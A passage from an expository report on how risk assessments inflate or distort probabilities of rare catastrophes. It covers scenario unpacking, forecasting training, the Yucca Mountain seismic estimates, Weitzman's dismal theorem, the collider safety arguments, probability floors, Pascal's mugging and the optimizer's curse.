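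The foxes were probably most affected because they readily see how an outcome could come about, a habit that normally helps them. They can find some support for every scenario, while hedgehogs dismiss most of them.

Such exercises commonly end by having people adjust their probabilities until they add up to 100 per cent. When the foxes did this, they did not return to their original forecasts, and their accuracy fell to the level of the hedgehogs. In an invented example, an expert first gives a break-up of Canada 20 per cent and a united Canada 80 per cent. After the branching, the break-up scenarios add up to 70 per cent and the others to 88 per cent, for a total of 158 per cent. Dividing everything by 1.58 brings the total back to 100 per cent, but a break-up now has a probability of 44 per cent, so the shift towards a break-up remains.

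Collins suggests that people who recommend scenario development should take this possible harm seriously. He extends the warning to pre-mortems, in which a team imagines that its plan has failed and asks why, and to red teaming, in which people try to defeat the plan. The warning is fair for anyone who takes probabilities from such an exercise, but it matters less when the purpose is to find unnoticed hazards, because Tetlock measured the accuracy of forecasts, not the usefulness of the list.

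### When details raise or lower a probability

The branches of a list are alternatives, joined by OR. A single scenario can also gain steps joined by AND, and each added step should make it less likely or leave its probability unchanged. An explosion at the chemical store must be at least as likely as an explosion there that happens because a forklift hits a valve and the gas reaches a heater, since every case of the second is also a case of the first. People commit the conjunction fallacy when they judge the detailed version more likely than the general one. The details supply a cause and make the explosion easier to picture, and people seem to treat a story's coherence as a sign that it will happen.

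This error differs from the one in Tetlock's exercise, where people raised a total that should have stayed the same. Here the probability should usually fall, but people may leave it unchanged or even raise it. A scenario report can produce both errors if it lists many alternatives and tells each one as a vivid story.

People can overestimate the probability of a scenario when it is told as one story. Asking for the probability of each step and multiplying does not reliably solve this, because the result can be too low. If a scenario has ten steps and analysts give none of them more than 90 per cent, even assuming all the earlier steps have happened, the product can't exceed 35 per cent. The same analysts might have given the whole sequence 60 per cent.

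Listing alternatives can also lower an estimate. Steven Sloman and colleagues reported in 2004 that the effect of unpacking depends on which examples the description names. The judged probability hardly changed when they unpacked a category into typical examples, but it fell when they named atypical examples followed by a general phrase for the rest. They proposed that people understand a category through its typical members, so naming atypical ones draws attention away from the cases that make the event seem likely.

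This seriously challenges the assumption that parts always receive at least as much support as the whole. It also means that adding far-fetched scenarios may lower an estimate. Someone who reads that the chemical store could suffer "a meteorite strike, an attack by a former employee or any other serious accident" may conclude that a serious accident is rather unlikely, even though the description still covers fires and leaks.

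Which effect is larger probably depends on how analysts ask for the probability. If they ask for one probability covering the whole list, a few absurd scenarios can lower it. If they ask for a probability for each scenario and add the answers, even an absurd scenario adds the smallest number people are willing to write down. Risk assessments that score each scenario separately are therefore more prone to inflation than a single question would be.

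### Asking for surprises

The wording of the request also affects how extreme the scenarios are. In a common form of scenario planning, participants draw a diagram of the causes of an outcome, then choose its two most extreme values that are still "plausible". Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, tested whether that word matters. They gave 264 people, recruited online, diagrams of what drives COVID-19 deaths in England and house prices in the United Kingdom, and a recent figure for each. They asked for a high and a low future value that would be "surprising", "plausible" or "probable". Each person saw only one of the three words.

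The table shows the average gap between the high and low values. For each subject, about half of the answers came from a simple diagram and the rest from a more complex one.

| Word used | House prices, simple diagram | House prices, complex diagram | Monthly deaths, simple diagram | Monthly deaths, complex diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprising | £174,251 | £212,619 | 39,935 | 10,120 |
| Plausible | £100,123 | £82,857 | 4,032 | 10,739 |
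| Probable | £66,413 | £85,378 | 5,123 | 5,172 |

The word "surprising" clearly widened the range for house prices. The result for deaths is also statistically significant, but it depends heavily on the group with the simple diagram, whose answers varied so much that a few very large ones may account for the average. With the complex diagram, "plausible" produced a slightly wider range than "surprising". "Plausible" and "probable" gave similar results overall, with a modest difference for house prices. The diagram's complexity had no significant effect in either case, which suggests that extra causal detail does not by itself make people imagine more extreme outcomes.

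Derbyshire and colleagues conclude that planners who want to prepare for extremes should ask for surprising scenarios rather than plausible ones, because people take "plausible" to mean much the same as "probable". They also argue that a residual category such as "other" doesn't prevent people from being surprised by what is in it, so assessors should list as many possibilities as they can. The pruned fault tree results support this, since people give "other" too little probability. But partition dependence is a reason for caution, because people may then give too much probability to each possibility that is listed separately.

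The experiment measured how far people stretched a value, not how likely they thought that value was. Its participants weren't specialists, and they worked alone for about 20 minutes, whereas groups in real exercises can work for days. Still, it shows that an organiser can make the worst case on a list considerably worse by changing one word. This does no harm if everyone remembers that the word produced the extreme value, but it becomes inflation if a later reader takes the value as evidence of what experts expect.

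### What reduces the distortion

Checking that the probabilities of exclusive outcomes add up to one is easy and catches the worst errors. It can't catch partition dependence, because a person's estimates can be biased towards equal shares and still add up to one. The students with the pruned fault trees gave answers that summed to 100 but were still badly distorted. Tetlock's foxes show that correcting the sum can also leave the forecast worse than before.

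A more careful correction would keep an expert's answer to the simple question and rescale the scenarios to fit it. If the expert gave a break-up a 20 per cent chance before the branching, the break-up scenarios should add up to 20 per cent and the others to 80. The expert could still change the 20 per cent, but would have to name the fact or argument that justified the change. This prevents a longer list from accidentally raising the probability of a break-up. But the first answer may be too low, particularly if the expert gave it with little idea of what could go wrong.

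Assessors can also ask the same question with the possibilities divided in two different ways. In the example above, the answers were 3.2 per cent with one catastrophic branch and 4.7 per cent with four. Quadrupling the number of branches multiplied the odds by 1.52, and ln 1.52 / ln 4 recovers the λ of 0.3. The formula then recovers the assessor's own odds of 1 to 99. Real people's answers would be less regular, and someone who remembers the first answer will probably repeat it, so separate groups should see the two versions. Even without the formula, a large gap between the groups would show that the estimates depend partly on how the possibilities are listed.

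Asking for a range instead of a single number does not remove the problem. In two studies, *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* found that people without special training still leaned towards equal shares when they gave a lower and an upper probability. Asking for frequencies is more promising. Tversky and Koehler found that the parts tended less strongly to add up to more than the whole when people judged frequencies instead of probabilities. For example, an engineer could estimate how many of 10,000 similar stores would have a fire in a year. But for a technology that exists in only one or two places, people would have to imagine almost all of the cases.

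The largest test of training comes from a forecasting tournament that the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, an American government agency, sponsored between 2011 and 2013. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned forecasters to no training, scenario training or probability training. Each course took about 45 minutes. Scenario training taught forecasters to imagine more futures, use decision trees, and avoid predicting too much change or giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than one. Probability training taught them to start from a reference class (a set of similar past cases), average several estimates, and watch for overconfidence.

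Mellers and colleagues scored each forecast by squaring the gap between the stated probability and what happened, and adding the results for all the possible outcomes. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible score. On a question with two outcomes, someone who says 90 per cent scores 0.02 if right and 1.62 if wrong, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.50. These are average first-year scores, by when people made the forecast, for questions that stayed open for at least a month:

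| Forecasters | Training | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | None | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Alone | Scenario | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Alone | Probability | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| In teams | None | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| In teams | Scenario | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| In teams | Probability | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

Across all the questions, forecasters given scenario training were more accurate than those given none, and those given probability training were more accurate still. The differences are modest, but impressive given that the training took 45 minutes and its effect lasted through months of forecasting. The researchers kept only probability training for the second year, when it again improved accuracy.

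Scenario training improved forecasts in the tournament, although Tetlock's scenario exercise had made the foxes less accurate. The difference may be that the course taught people to check that their probabilities added up and let them decide how many scenarios to consider, whereas the exercise made them assign a probability to every combination. Nobody can confirm this from the scores, because the experiment did not test the course's lessons separately.

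The tournament's questions also differed from catastrophic risk in ways that favour training. They stayed open for 102 days on average, and the forecasters eventually learned whether they were right. People who estimate the risk of human extinction, as in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, get no comparable feedback. The more successful course also relied on reference classes. Analysts at the chemical store could count accidents at similar stores, but for a technology with no history they would first have to decide what counts as similar, and well-trained forecasters could disagree widely about that.

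## How statistical models produce events larger than any observed

Analysts can avoid some of the biases of human judgment by fitting a statistical distribution to past measurements. But most such distributions have no maximum, so they give some probability to events far larger than any recorded. An analyst who considers ever lower probabilities will eventually reach those events, so the worst case can become much worse without anyone describing a new scenario.

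### Earthquakes at Yucca Mountain

The US government chose Yucca Mountain, in Nevada, as the place to bury its high-level radioactive waste. *Probabilistic seismic hazard analyses for ground motions and fault displacement* (2001) describes a study, completed in 1998, that estimated how strong earthquake shaking at the site would be at annual probabilities of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. *Yucca Mountain Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Stamatakos, 2017) puts the peak acceleration at the 1 in 10,000 level at about 0.7 times the acceleration due to gravity (0.7 g).

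Analysts later extended the same curves to one in 100 million a year, because the repository's safety rules covered events that rare. Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues (2013), in *Extreme Ground Motions and Yucca Mountain*, give the results:

| Chance per year of stronger shaking | Peak acceleration | Peak velocity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 3 g | 3 m/s |
| 1 in 10 million | 6 g | 6.5 m/s |
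| 1 in 100 million | 11 g | 13 m/s |

The largest values in a collection of more than 100,000 recordings were 2.4 g and 3.2 m/s, though the collection did not include a 2008 Japanese earthquake that reached 4 g vertically. The first row is therefore close to what instruments have measured, and the last row is far beyond it. Engineers also scaled up records of real earthquakes to match the curves. *The Need for Upper Bounds on Seismic Ground Motion* (Strasser, Bommer and Abrahamson, 2004) reports that some of the scaled records for the 1 in 10 million level reached 20 g and almost 18 m/s.

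Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues wrote in *Report of the Workshop on Extreme Ground Motions at Yucca Mountain* (2006) that "at least some" qualified seismologists considered such values "physically unrealizable", and by 2013 they had changed "at least some" to "most".

The bottom row shows the shaking that has a one in 100 million chance of being exceeded each year. Large earthquakes strike the nearby faults about once every 50,000 to 100,000 years, so only one in 1,000 to 2,000 of them would exceed that shaking. Estimating it is therefore more reasonable than the annual chance may suggest for a mountain whose rock is only 12.8 million years old.

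### An unbounded tail and an uncertain expert

The experts assumed that ground motion follows a lognormal distribution, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve. In a simplified model by Hanks and colleagues (2013), a large earthquake happens once every 30,000 years and produces a median velocity of 0.125 m/s at the depth of the waste. The standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.70, so each standard deviation above the median roughly doubles the velocity.

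To find the velocity with a one-in-a-million chance of being exceeded each year, an analyst first calculates the share of large earthquakes that would exceed it, which is 30,000 / 1,000,000, or 3 per cent. The top 3 per cent of a bell curve begins 1.88 standard deviations above the middle, so the velocity is 0.125 × e^(0.70 × 1.88), or 0.47 m/s.

The table repeats this calculation for other probabilities and adds a hypothetical disagreement among seven experts. Six use the standard deviation of 0.70, but the seventh is less sure and uses 1.05. The analysts average the seven probabilities with equal weights, as the 1998 study did.

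| Chance per year | Share of large earthquakes | Velocity if all seven use 0.70 | Velocity if one uses 1.05 | Seventh expert's share of the averaged probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 30% | 0.18 m/s | 0.18 m/s | 17% |
| 1 in 1 million | 3% | 0.47 m/s | 0.52 m/s | 41% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.3% | 0.86 m/s | 1.17 m/s | 80% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.03% | 1.38 m/s | 2.55 m/s | 98% |

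The velocity keeps rising because a lognormal distribution has no maximum. The experts' disagreement hardly affects the first row, but in the last row the least certain expert determines almost the whole result, because the other six consider such strong shaking so unlikely that their probabilities add almost nothing to the average.

Something similar happened in the real study, where the experts also stated how unsure they were about the median and the standard deviation. Near the end of the project, one of the seven experts greatly increased his uncertainty about earthquakes close to the site. He wanted to allow for the possibility that all the models were wrong, and he was concerned that precariously balanced rocks in the area were still standing, although the models predicted shaking that should have toppled them. The rocks were evidence of weaker shaking, but he widened his range equally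 in both directions, which also raised the extreme values. Hanks and colleagues (2006) report that, at a probability of one in a million a year, his estimates made up about 50 per cent of the total for acceleration and 30 per cent for velocity, compared with 14 per cent for an equal share. They add that he was by no means the only cause of the extreme values. None of the experts knew what their models implied at such low probabilities, because the study had concentrated on 1 in 10,000.

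The obvious remedy is to cut off the tail of the distribution. For a hypothetical site, Strasser and colleagues show that cutting it at three rather than six standard deviations hardly matters at an annual probability of 1 in 10,000, but the choice largely determines the result at 1 in 10 million or less. At Yucca Mountain, however, an analysis presented at the 2004 workshop found that a cut at three standard deviations would make little difference even at 1 in 100 million. Large earthquakes are so rare there that the extreme results came mostly from values within about 3.5 standard deviations of the median, combined with the experts' uncertainty about the median.

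The measurements don't show where to cut off the curve either. Hanks and colleagues (2013) found that recorded velocities follow the lognormal curve up to at least three standard deviations. Stamatakos describes a study of aftershocks in Taiwan in which the curve predicted more very large accelerations than were recorded. That suggests the real tail may be thinner, but aftershocks of one earthquake are weak evidence about Nevada.

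Some people on the project argued that the extreme values needed no explanation as long as the repository could withstand them. Leon Reiter of the US Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board disagreed. He warned that unrealistic estimates of shaking could distort engineers' understanding of how the repository would behave, lead to unreasonable costs and undermine scientific confidence in the assessment.

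### Limits from the rock itself

In early 2005, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Evaluation of Nevada Test Site Ground Motion and Rock Property Data* still reported that there was no generally accepted way to set an upper limit on ground motion. Andrews, Hanks and Whitney (2007), in *Physical limits on ground motion at Yucca Mountain*, calculated a limit from the strength of the rock. Their hypothetical earthquake released nearly all the stress on the nearest major fault and moved the ground surface by 15 metres, more than twice the largest movement known from any earthquake of that type. Even so, the horizontal velocity at the depth of the waste could not exceed 3.6 m/s.

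For an annual probability of one in 100 million, the 1998 curve implies about 11 m/s at that depth, so the 3.6 m/s limit lowers the figure by about two-thirds. The limit makes no difference at annual probabilities above about 3 in 10 million, where the curve was already below it. The vertical limit of 5.7 m/s was higher than the 1998 estimates even at one in 100 million, so it did not change them. Both limits depend on assumptions about the stress in the fault, the friction as it slips and how the rock yields.

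Earlier ceilings are a reason for caution. Strasser and colleagues list proposed maximum accelerations that began at 0.5 g and later reached 2 g, and show that the proposals rose to some extent with the largest recorded values. The newer limit has a better physical basis than most of these, but it still comes from a model.

Unbroken rock is another kind of evidence. Much of the repository would lie in volcanic rock full of cavities, which strong shaking should have fractured. *Peak Ground Velocities for Seismic Events at Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2005), a report by the project's contractor, used laboratory tests and computer models to estimate that visible damage would begin at 1.0 to 2.3 m/s with one set of rock properties and 1.8 to 4.9 m/s with another. Since the tunnels showed no such damage, the contractor treated these ranges as an upper bound and used them to bound the hazard curve.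 The unbounded estimate for an annual probability of one in 10 million had been about 5 m/s, so the reduction could be from very small to about 80 per cent.

*Peak Ground Velocities for Seismic Events at Yucca Mountain, Nevada* acknowledges that nobody had examined the tunnels specifically for earthquake damage, and that the data could not prove stronger shaking was rare enough to ignore. Unbroken rock, like a clean accident record, provides little evidence about the rarest events. If damaging shaking had a one in 100 million chance of occurring each year, the rock would have had an 88 per cent chance of surviving all 12.8 million years.

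Hanks and colleagues (2013) used the same reasoning to calculate how much too high the 1998 curve was. According to that curve, shaking strong enough to damage the weaker version of the rock should happen about 4.5 times in a million years, or 54 times in 12 million. For the rock to have even a 5 per cent chance of surviving, the expected number would have to be no more than about 3, so the curve was at least 18 times too high at that velocity. For the stronger version, the factor was only 2.7.

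They also applied the method to the balanced rocks. Tripod, a stack about 1.5 metres tall, has probably been fragile for 60,000 to 75,000 years. For it to have a 5 per cent chance of surviving that long, the 1998 probabilities would have to be 22 to 27 times lower. For the other rocks, the factor ranged from about 5 to 39. But these rocks would topple at ground velocities of only about 0.1 to 0.3 m/s, so they test the estimates for moderate shaking rather than the extreme tail. It is also uncertain how long they have been fragile. If they became fragile only 15,000 years ago, the most recent date considered, they no longer clearly contradict the 1998 curve.

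The US Energy Department eventually lowered its curves for the licence application. Stamatakos reports that it combined the evidence from unbroken rock with a limit on the stress an earthquake can release, and that the stress limit made the larger difference. A new panel of experts had estimated that limit, so the lower curves still relied partly on expert judgment.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

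At Yucca Mountain, uncertainty about the spread of a distribution made rare events larger. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman showed that such uncertainty can also make the expected loss infinite. In his model, the logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve whose spread people have to estimate from limited data. Averaging over the possible spreads produces a fat tail, in which probability falls much more slowly than in a bell curve as outcomes become more extreme.

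The other ingredient is a utility function, a formula for how much people value each level of consumption. In many standard formulas, the loss of utility grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. One example is −1/c, where c is consumption as a fraction of today's. Under this formula, falling to a tenth of today's consumption lowers utility by 9 units, and falling to a hundredth lowers it by 99.

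| Consumption falls to | Loss of utility | Probability with a fat tail | Added expected loss | Probability with a thinner tail | Added expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 9 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.0090 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.0090 |
| 1/100 | 99 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0099 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0010 |
| 1/1,000 | 999 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0100 | 1 in 10 million | 0.0001 |

With the fat tail, every further row adds about 0.01, so the total grows without limit, while the total with the thinner tail never exceeds about 0.0101. In Weitzman's version, which he called the "dismal theorem", there is no limit, under his assumptions, to how much people should give up today for one guaranteed extra unit of consumption in the future.

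William Nordhaus, another economist, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that this happens only under restrictive conditions. The tail must be fat enough that losses grow faster than their probability falls, and the utility function must have no floor. He also objected that such a function implies people would give up almost everything to remove a minute chance of extinction, which is not how people treat small risks.

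Nordhaus was right that a floor on consumption makes the expected loss finite, but Weitzman had already considered one and argued that the answer would then depend heavily on where the floor was set. In the table, the fat tail gives an expected loss of about 0.03 if consumption can't fall below a thousandth of today's level, and about 0.06 if it can't fall below a millionth. No observation can settle which floor is correct, so the theorem is better understood as a warning about sensitivity than as proof that any real risk is infinite.

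### Ceilings on harm

Some technologies have a physical limit on the harm they can cause because they can release only what they contain. The invented chemical store cannot leak more gas than its tanks hold, and a dam cannot release more water than is in its reservoir. If calculations showed that releasing all of the store's gas could not harm anyone in the distant city, analysts could justifiably remove the scenario in which 20,000 people die there. The number of warheads and the means to deliver them limit the direct destruction from nuclear arsenals, but they limit any later effects on climate and food less clearly.

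A pathogen can multiply after its release, so assessors can infer little about the possible harm from the size of the original stock. Software is also easy to copy, and a general-purpose AI system might cause harm through several other technologies. A shortage of computer chips or laboratory equipment could still block a particular route to catastrophe, but assessors would have to show that every other serious route had a limit too.

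When analysts can't establish a lower limit, the only certain ceiling on deaths may be the whole population. This limits severity but gives no information about probability. The physical limit at Yucca Mountain was useful because it lay below the disputed values and so gave them a probability of zero. A ceiling set at the whole population doesn't rule out the disputed outcome, in which everyone dies.

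Suppose analysts fit a curve to accidents that kill at least 1,000 people, and accidents become ten times rarer with each tenfold increase in deaths. Under that curve, one in 8 million such accidents would kill at least 8 billion people. If accidents become only about three times rarer with each tenfold increase, the figure is one in 2,800. Capping the death toll at the world's population leaves both probabilities unchanged. Records of smaller accidents may not be enough to show which curve is right.

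## How small probabilities add up, and how one extreme outcome can outweigh the rest

The ceilings on ground motion at Yucca Mountain held only if the models behind them were right, and the same is true of every calculated probability. This rarely matters for ordinary risks, but when the calculated probability is very low, a mistake in the reasoning can be much more likely than the event.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, expressed this as a formula. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument about it is sound, then

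P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A),

where P(X | A) is the probability of X if A is true. A safety report supplies only P(X | A). Suppose it says one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. The first term is almost exactly one in a billion, but the second is one in a million. The total is about 1,000 times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the reader's two guesses. If the report had said 10 per cent, the same guesses would have changed it only to 9.99 per cent.

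The chance of a flaw may be higher than one in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinised as closely as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Physicists make serious mistakes too. In 1954, the Castle Bravo nuclear test released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, because the designers had left the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7, out of their model.

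### The collider safety reports

Ord and colleagues applied the formula to two machines that smash particles together at almost the speed of light, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York State and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva. Critics feared that a collision might create a black hole, or a speck of "strange matter" that would turn the whole Earth into strange matter. The main reassurance was that cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time, many of them more energetic, without destroying the Moon or stars.

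A key analysis in the RHIC safety report used this evidence to put the chance of a strange matter disaster below two in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in the argument. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent. If the chance of disaster given an error were one in 1,000, the resulting risk would be about three in a million, or 1,500 times the published limit.

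The argument did have a flaw. RHIC had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody could have observed its destruction. After correcting for this, they still put the risk below one in a trillion per year. The episode supports the claim that experts miss flaws in safety arguments, but not a high value for P(X | not A), because the estimated risk remained very low after the correction.

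The LHC debate centred on black holes. A 2008 analysis by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano argued that any the collider produced should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they should keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have created dangerous ones. If they were both stable and neutral, any that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. The analysis gave no probability of disaster, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke at a conference of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. Under the formula, it hardly matters whether this number is 10⁻⁴⁰ or 10⁻¹², because either would be negligible compared with the chance of a flaw in the analysis.

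Ord and colleagues therefore asked how small the second term would have to be. The destruction of the Earth would have killed the 6.5 billion people then alive. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, the total probability of disaster must stay below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the chance of a flaw were only one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. Ord and colleagues considered it "overly bold" to assume a chance that low without a substantive argument, and concluded that the safety report should not settle the question.

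They gave no argument for a value above 0.15 per cent either. If a safety argument fails, a reader should fall back on the risk estimate they would have made without it, and physicists who doubt that the machine could make black holes might reasonably believe the risk is far smaller. The formula shows that the decision depends on this estimate but doesn't give its value.

Ord and colleagues also answered the objection, among others, that more uncertainty could lower the probability as easily as raise it. That is true in general, but a probability of one in a billion can fall by almost nothing. Another objection is that no argument can ever rule out a flaw. They replied that independent arguments reduce the problem. If two such arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance that both fail is one in a million. The three black hole arguments have this advantage, although arguments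 that rely on the same physics can fail together.

A third objection is that the method would rule out even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that doing so won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues replied that, without a plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel. They accepted that their own argument might also be flawed. But even if there were a 90 per cent chance that readers should take the report's figure of one in a billion at face value, the estimate would still be about one in 10 million, a hundred times higher than the report's.

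### Adding up the floors

An assessor who uses the same two guesses of one in 1,000 in every calculation will never give a scenario a probability below one in a million, however far-fetched it is. This minimum cannot apply to everything. In a lottery with 10 million tickets and one winner, giving each ticket at least a one-in-a-million chance would make the probabilities add up to at least 1,000 per cent. The assessor has to judge separately, for each scenario, what would follow if the reassuring argument failed.

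A floor can also come from habit, as when an assessor never writes down less than 0.1 per cent. If 200 scenarios each get that figure, the chance that at least one of them happens depends on how they are related:

| Relation between the 200 scenarios | Calculation | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| No two can both happen | 200 × 0.001 | 20% |
| They are independent | 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ | 18% |
| All need the same cause, which has a 0.2% chance; each then has a 50% chance | 0.002 × (1 − 0.5²⁰⁰) | 0.2% |
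| They are one event described in 200 ways | 0.001 | 0.1% |

The 200 individual probabilities are the same in every row, so checking them one at a time would not reveal the difference.

Real lists usually contain partial overlaps. At the invented chemical store, "a fire at night" and "a fire that starts in the office" might each have a probability of 0.1 per cent. If half of the night fires start in the office, the chance of either is 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.05, or 0.15 per cent. A list of 200 scenarios has 19,900 pairs, not counting larger groups, so correcting it this way would be impractical. It is easier to define the scenarios so that no event fits two of them, for example by sorting fires only by where they start. Assessors can also estimate the probability of a shared cause once, then ask what could follow from it.

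Shared causes make disasters rarer but larger. If each of the 200 scenarios kills 50 different people, the expected loss is 10 deaths in each of the first three rows. In the third row, the shared cause has a one in 500 chance of occurring, and if it does, about 100 scenarios happen together and kill about 5,000 people. An assessor who wrongly treated these scenarios as independent would overstate the chance of any disaster and greatly understate how bad it could be. The last row contains only one event, so the true expected loss is 0.05 deaths. Adding up the 200 entries counts the same 50 deaths 200 times.

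Probability floors set to allow for possible flaws in the analysis can also share a cause. If analysts used one computer model to dismiss all 200 scenarios, a single mistake in it could undermine every dismissal.

### One outcome that outweighs the rest

A single probability floor can determine a ranking if the outcome is bad enough. A regional accident with a 1 per cent chance of killing 10,000 people has an expected loss of 100 deaths. Human extinction with a one in a million chance of killing 8 billion has an expected loss of 8,000 deaths. But if that one in a million is a hundred times too high, the expected loss from extinction is 80 deaths and the regional accident ranks first.

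The extinction scenario ranks above the regional accident only if its probability is greater than one in 80 million. If the estimate of one in a million is just the product of two guesses about a flawed argument, no evidence distinguishes it from one in 80 million. The error can also misdirect money. A measure that halves the risk of the regional accident would save 50 lives on average, while one that reduces the risk of extinction by a hundredth would appear to save 80.

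In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) applied this reasoning to an extreme case, using a dialogue based on a problem that Eliezer Yudkowsky had named. An unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal thinks the chance that the mugger has such powers and will keep his word is one in 10 quadrillion. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal hands over the wallet because the expected return is 100 happy days and he gives up only one.

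The mugger wins because he names the reward after Pascal has named the probability. Anyone who adds scenarios to a list that gives each one a fixed minimum probability can do much the same by describing a worse outcome. The harm is limited to 8 billion deaths unless the assessor also counts everyone who might have lived in the future. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* replaces the magic with realistic beliefs about how everyday actions might, with infinitesimal probability, affect humanity's long-term future.

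One natural reply is that bigger promises deserve less belief. Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, noted that Pascal makes this point early in Bostrom's dialogue, when he doubts a promise of 20,000 livres more than a promise of 100, and that the mugger doesn't object. The economist Robin Hanson proposed a "leverage penalty", which reduces the probability of a claim in proportion to the number of people it would affect. According to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, Yudkowsky objected that this could penalise claims that are probable enough to take seriously. Applied to disasters, the penalty amounts to assuming that a disaster with ten times the deaths is ten times rarer.

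Changing the decision rule doesn't easily solve the problem either. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying man with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a 99.9 per cent chance of ten years, then a slightly lower chance of a hundred years, and so on. Each trade multiplies the reward by ten and cuts its probability by a thousandth. After 50,000 trades, his ticket offers 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and he dies that night.

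Each trade looked worthwhile, but together they were a disaster. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of such choices must have one of three unattractive features. A "timid" theory sometimes rules out taking a tiny extra risk, however large the gain. A "reckless" theory requires giving up any certain good for an arbitrarily small chance of something sufficiently better. The third kind of theory allows A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. The same problem arises with harms, for which they find timidity even less plausible.

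### Shrinking weak estimates

Some of the tendency to favour extreme outcomes comes from selection, which assessors can partly correct for without changing their decision rule. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that whoever picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if no individual estimate is biased. In an example quoted in EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero, and the estimates of their value have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest estimate will exceed the true value by 0.85. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* puts this gap at around 2 for 30 options, and with 200 it would be about 2.7.

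The same thing happens when assessors look for the worst scenario on a list. A longer list makes the top entry look worse even if none of the added scenarios is more dangerous, so selection alone produces scenario inflation.

Smith and Winkler's remedy, which they call "disciplined skepticism", is to shrink each estimate towards a prior, meaning what the assessor would have expected before making the estimate. The weaker the evidence, the closer the estimate should move to the prior. Suppose the assessor thinks scenarios like the extinction scenario typically have a probability of about one in a billion, give or take a factor of ten, and the new estimate is one in a million, give or take a factor of 100. If these ranges are standard deviations on a scale of powers of ten, the new estimate gets a weight of 1² / (1² + 2²), or one fifth. The new estimate is three powers of ten above the prior,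 so the assessor should move up from the prior by one fifth of that, or 0.6 of a power, to about one in 250 million.

At that probability, extinction has an expected loss of 32 deaths and ranks below the regional accident. But expected loss has to be calculated from the average probability, and one in 250 million is only the middle of the range. The high end raises the average to about one in 30 million, which gives about 270 deaths and puts extinction first again. With a prior of one in 10 billion, the average would give only about 40 deaths. Shrinkage has therefore reduced the original 8,000 expected deaths considerably, but the ranking still depends on a prior that nobody can check.

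Analysts can check how well the method works when they keep getting new results. Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, report that their version reduced bias more than existing methods, both in simulations and in real evaluations at Meta. Analysts of extinction risk have no comparable series of events to learn from. In a 2007 correction to the original paper, Smith and Winkler reported that an error in their simulation had produced some wrong figures, though the general findings remained.

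### Ignoring small probabilities

A simpler response is to ignore any possibility whose probability is below some threshold, whatever is at stake, as Monton (2019) argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*. This stops Pascal's mugger, but the threshold is hard to choose. *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* lists three proposals. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested one in 10,000, the chance of a 56-year-old man dying on a given day. His contemporary Condorcet suggested one in 144,768, and Monton one in 2 quadrillion. Buffon and Condorcet would have ignored the one in a million chance of extinction, but Monton would not.

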